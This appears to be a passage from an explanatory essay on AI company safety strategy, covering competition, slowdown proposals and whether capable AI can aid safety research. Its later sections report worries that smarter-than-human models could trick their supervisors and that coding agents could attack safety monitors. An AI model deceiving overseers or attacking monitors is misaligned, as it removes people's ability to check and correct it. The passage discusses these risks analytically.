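Amodei also believes that safety can help a company compete. He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and when they told the companies they had turned down, those companies became more interested in it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". If it works, safety attracts talented staff, who can then improve capability. The evidence is one executive's experience, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates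 may praise such practices to seem a good fit. Mowshowitz's larger objection, which Amodei acknowledges as a tension, is that Anthropic leads by example only by staying near the front, which makes its rivals hurry too. A practice that makes every model a little safer could still leave the world worse off if it comes with a faster race.

Some critics thought no slowdown would ever happen. In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of one, and that Elon Musk would never slow down. Three months later, Musk backed the direction of Amodei's proposal. But backing a proposal doesn't require anyone to slow down, and at the start of December VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement. Anthropic's postponed training run is better evidence that a leading company will sometimes accept a delay.

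### Can more capable AI make AI safer?

If capable AI can do safety research, a company that moves quickly might be able to offset some of the risk it creates. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious uses of AI. Mythos Preview gave this some support, because the skill that made the model dangerous also helped organisations find their own weaknesses. According to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic disclosed in November that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing, so cryptographers have time to respond. If criminals had found a practical attack first, the same capability would have done harm.

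When the goal is to make models themselves safer, AI agents could probably help most with failures that can be measured, such as cheating, because an agent can try many methods and keep whichever lowers the failure rate.

There is no such score for choosing what to work on. A company could use agents to fix known failures quickly and still need people to notice unknown ones, or to judge whether a better score means a safer model. That last judgement gets harder as models improve. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them. Such a model could also mislead the people supervising its safety research.

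Greater capability can also weaken safety measures that already work. A commenter on the Redwood Research post worries that much of the protection might disappear as coding agents get better at hacking, because companies rely on monitors that an agent could attack. A low level of harm today doesn't show that the safeguards are good, since it may be mainly due to the model's limited capabilities. In that case, a more capable model with the same safeguards would be more dangerous, even if it scored just as well on every safety test. The internal models that Mills's sources described are far more powerful than the public ones, so the public models' record is weak evidence about them.
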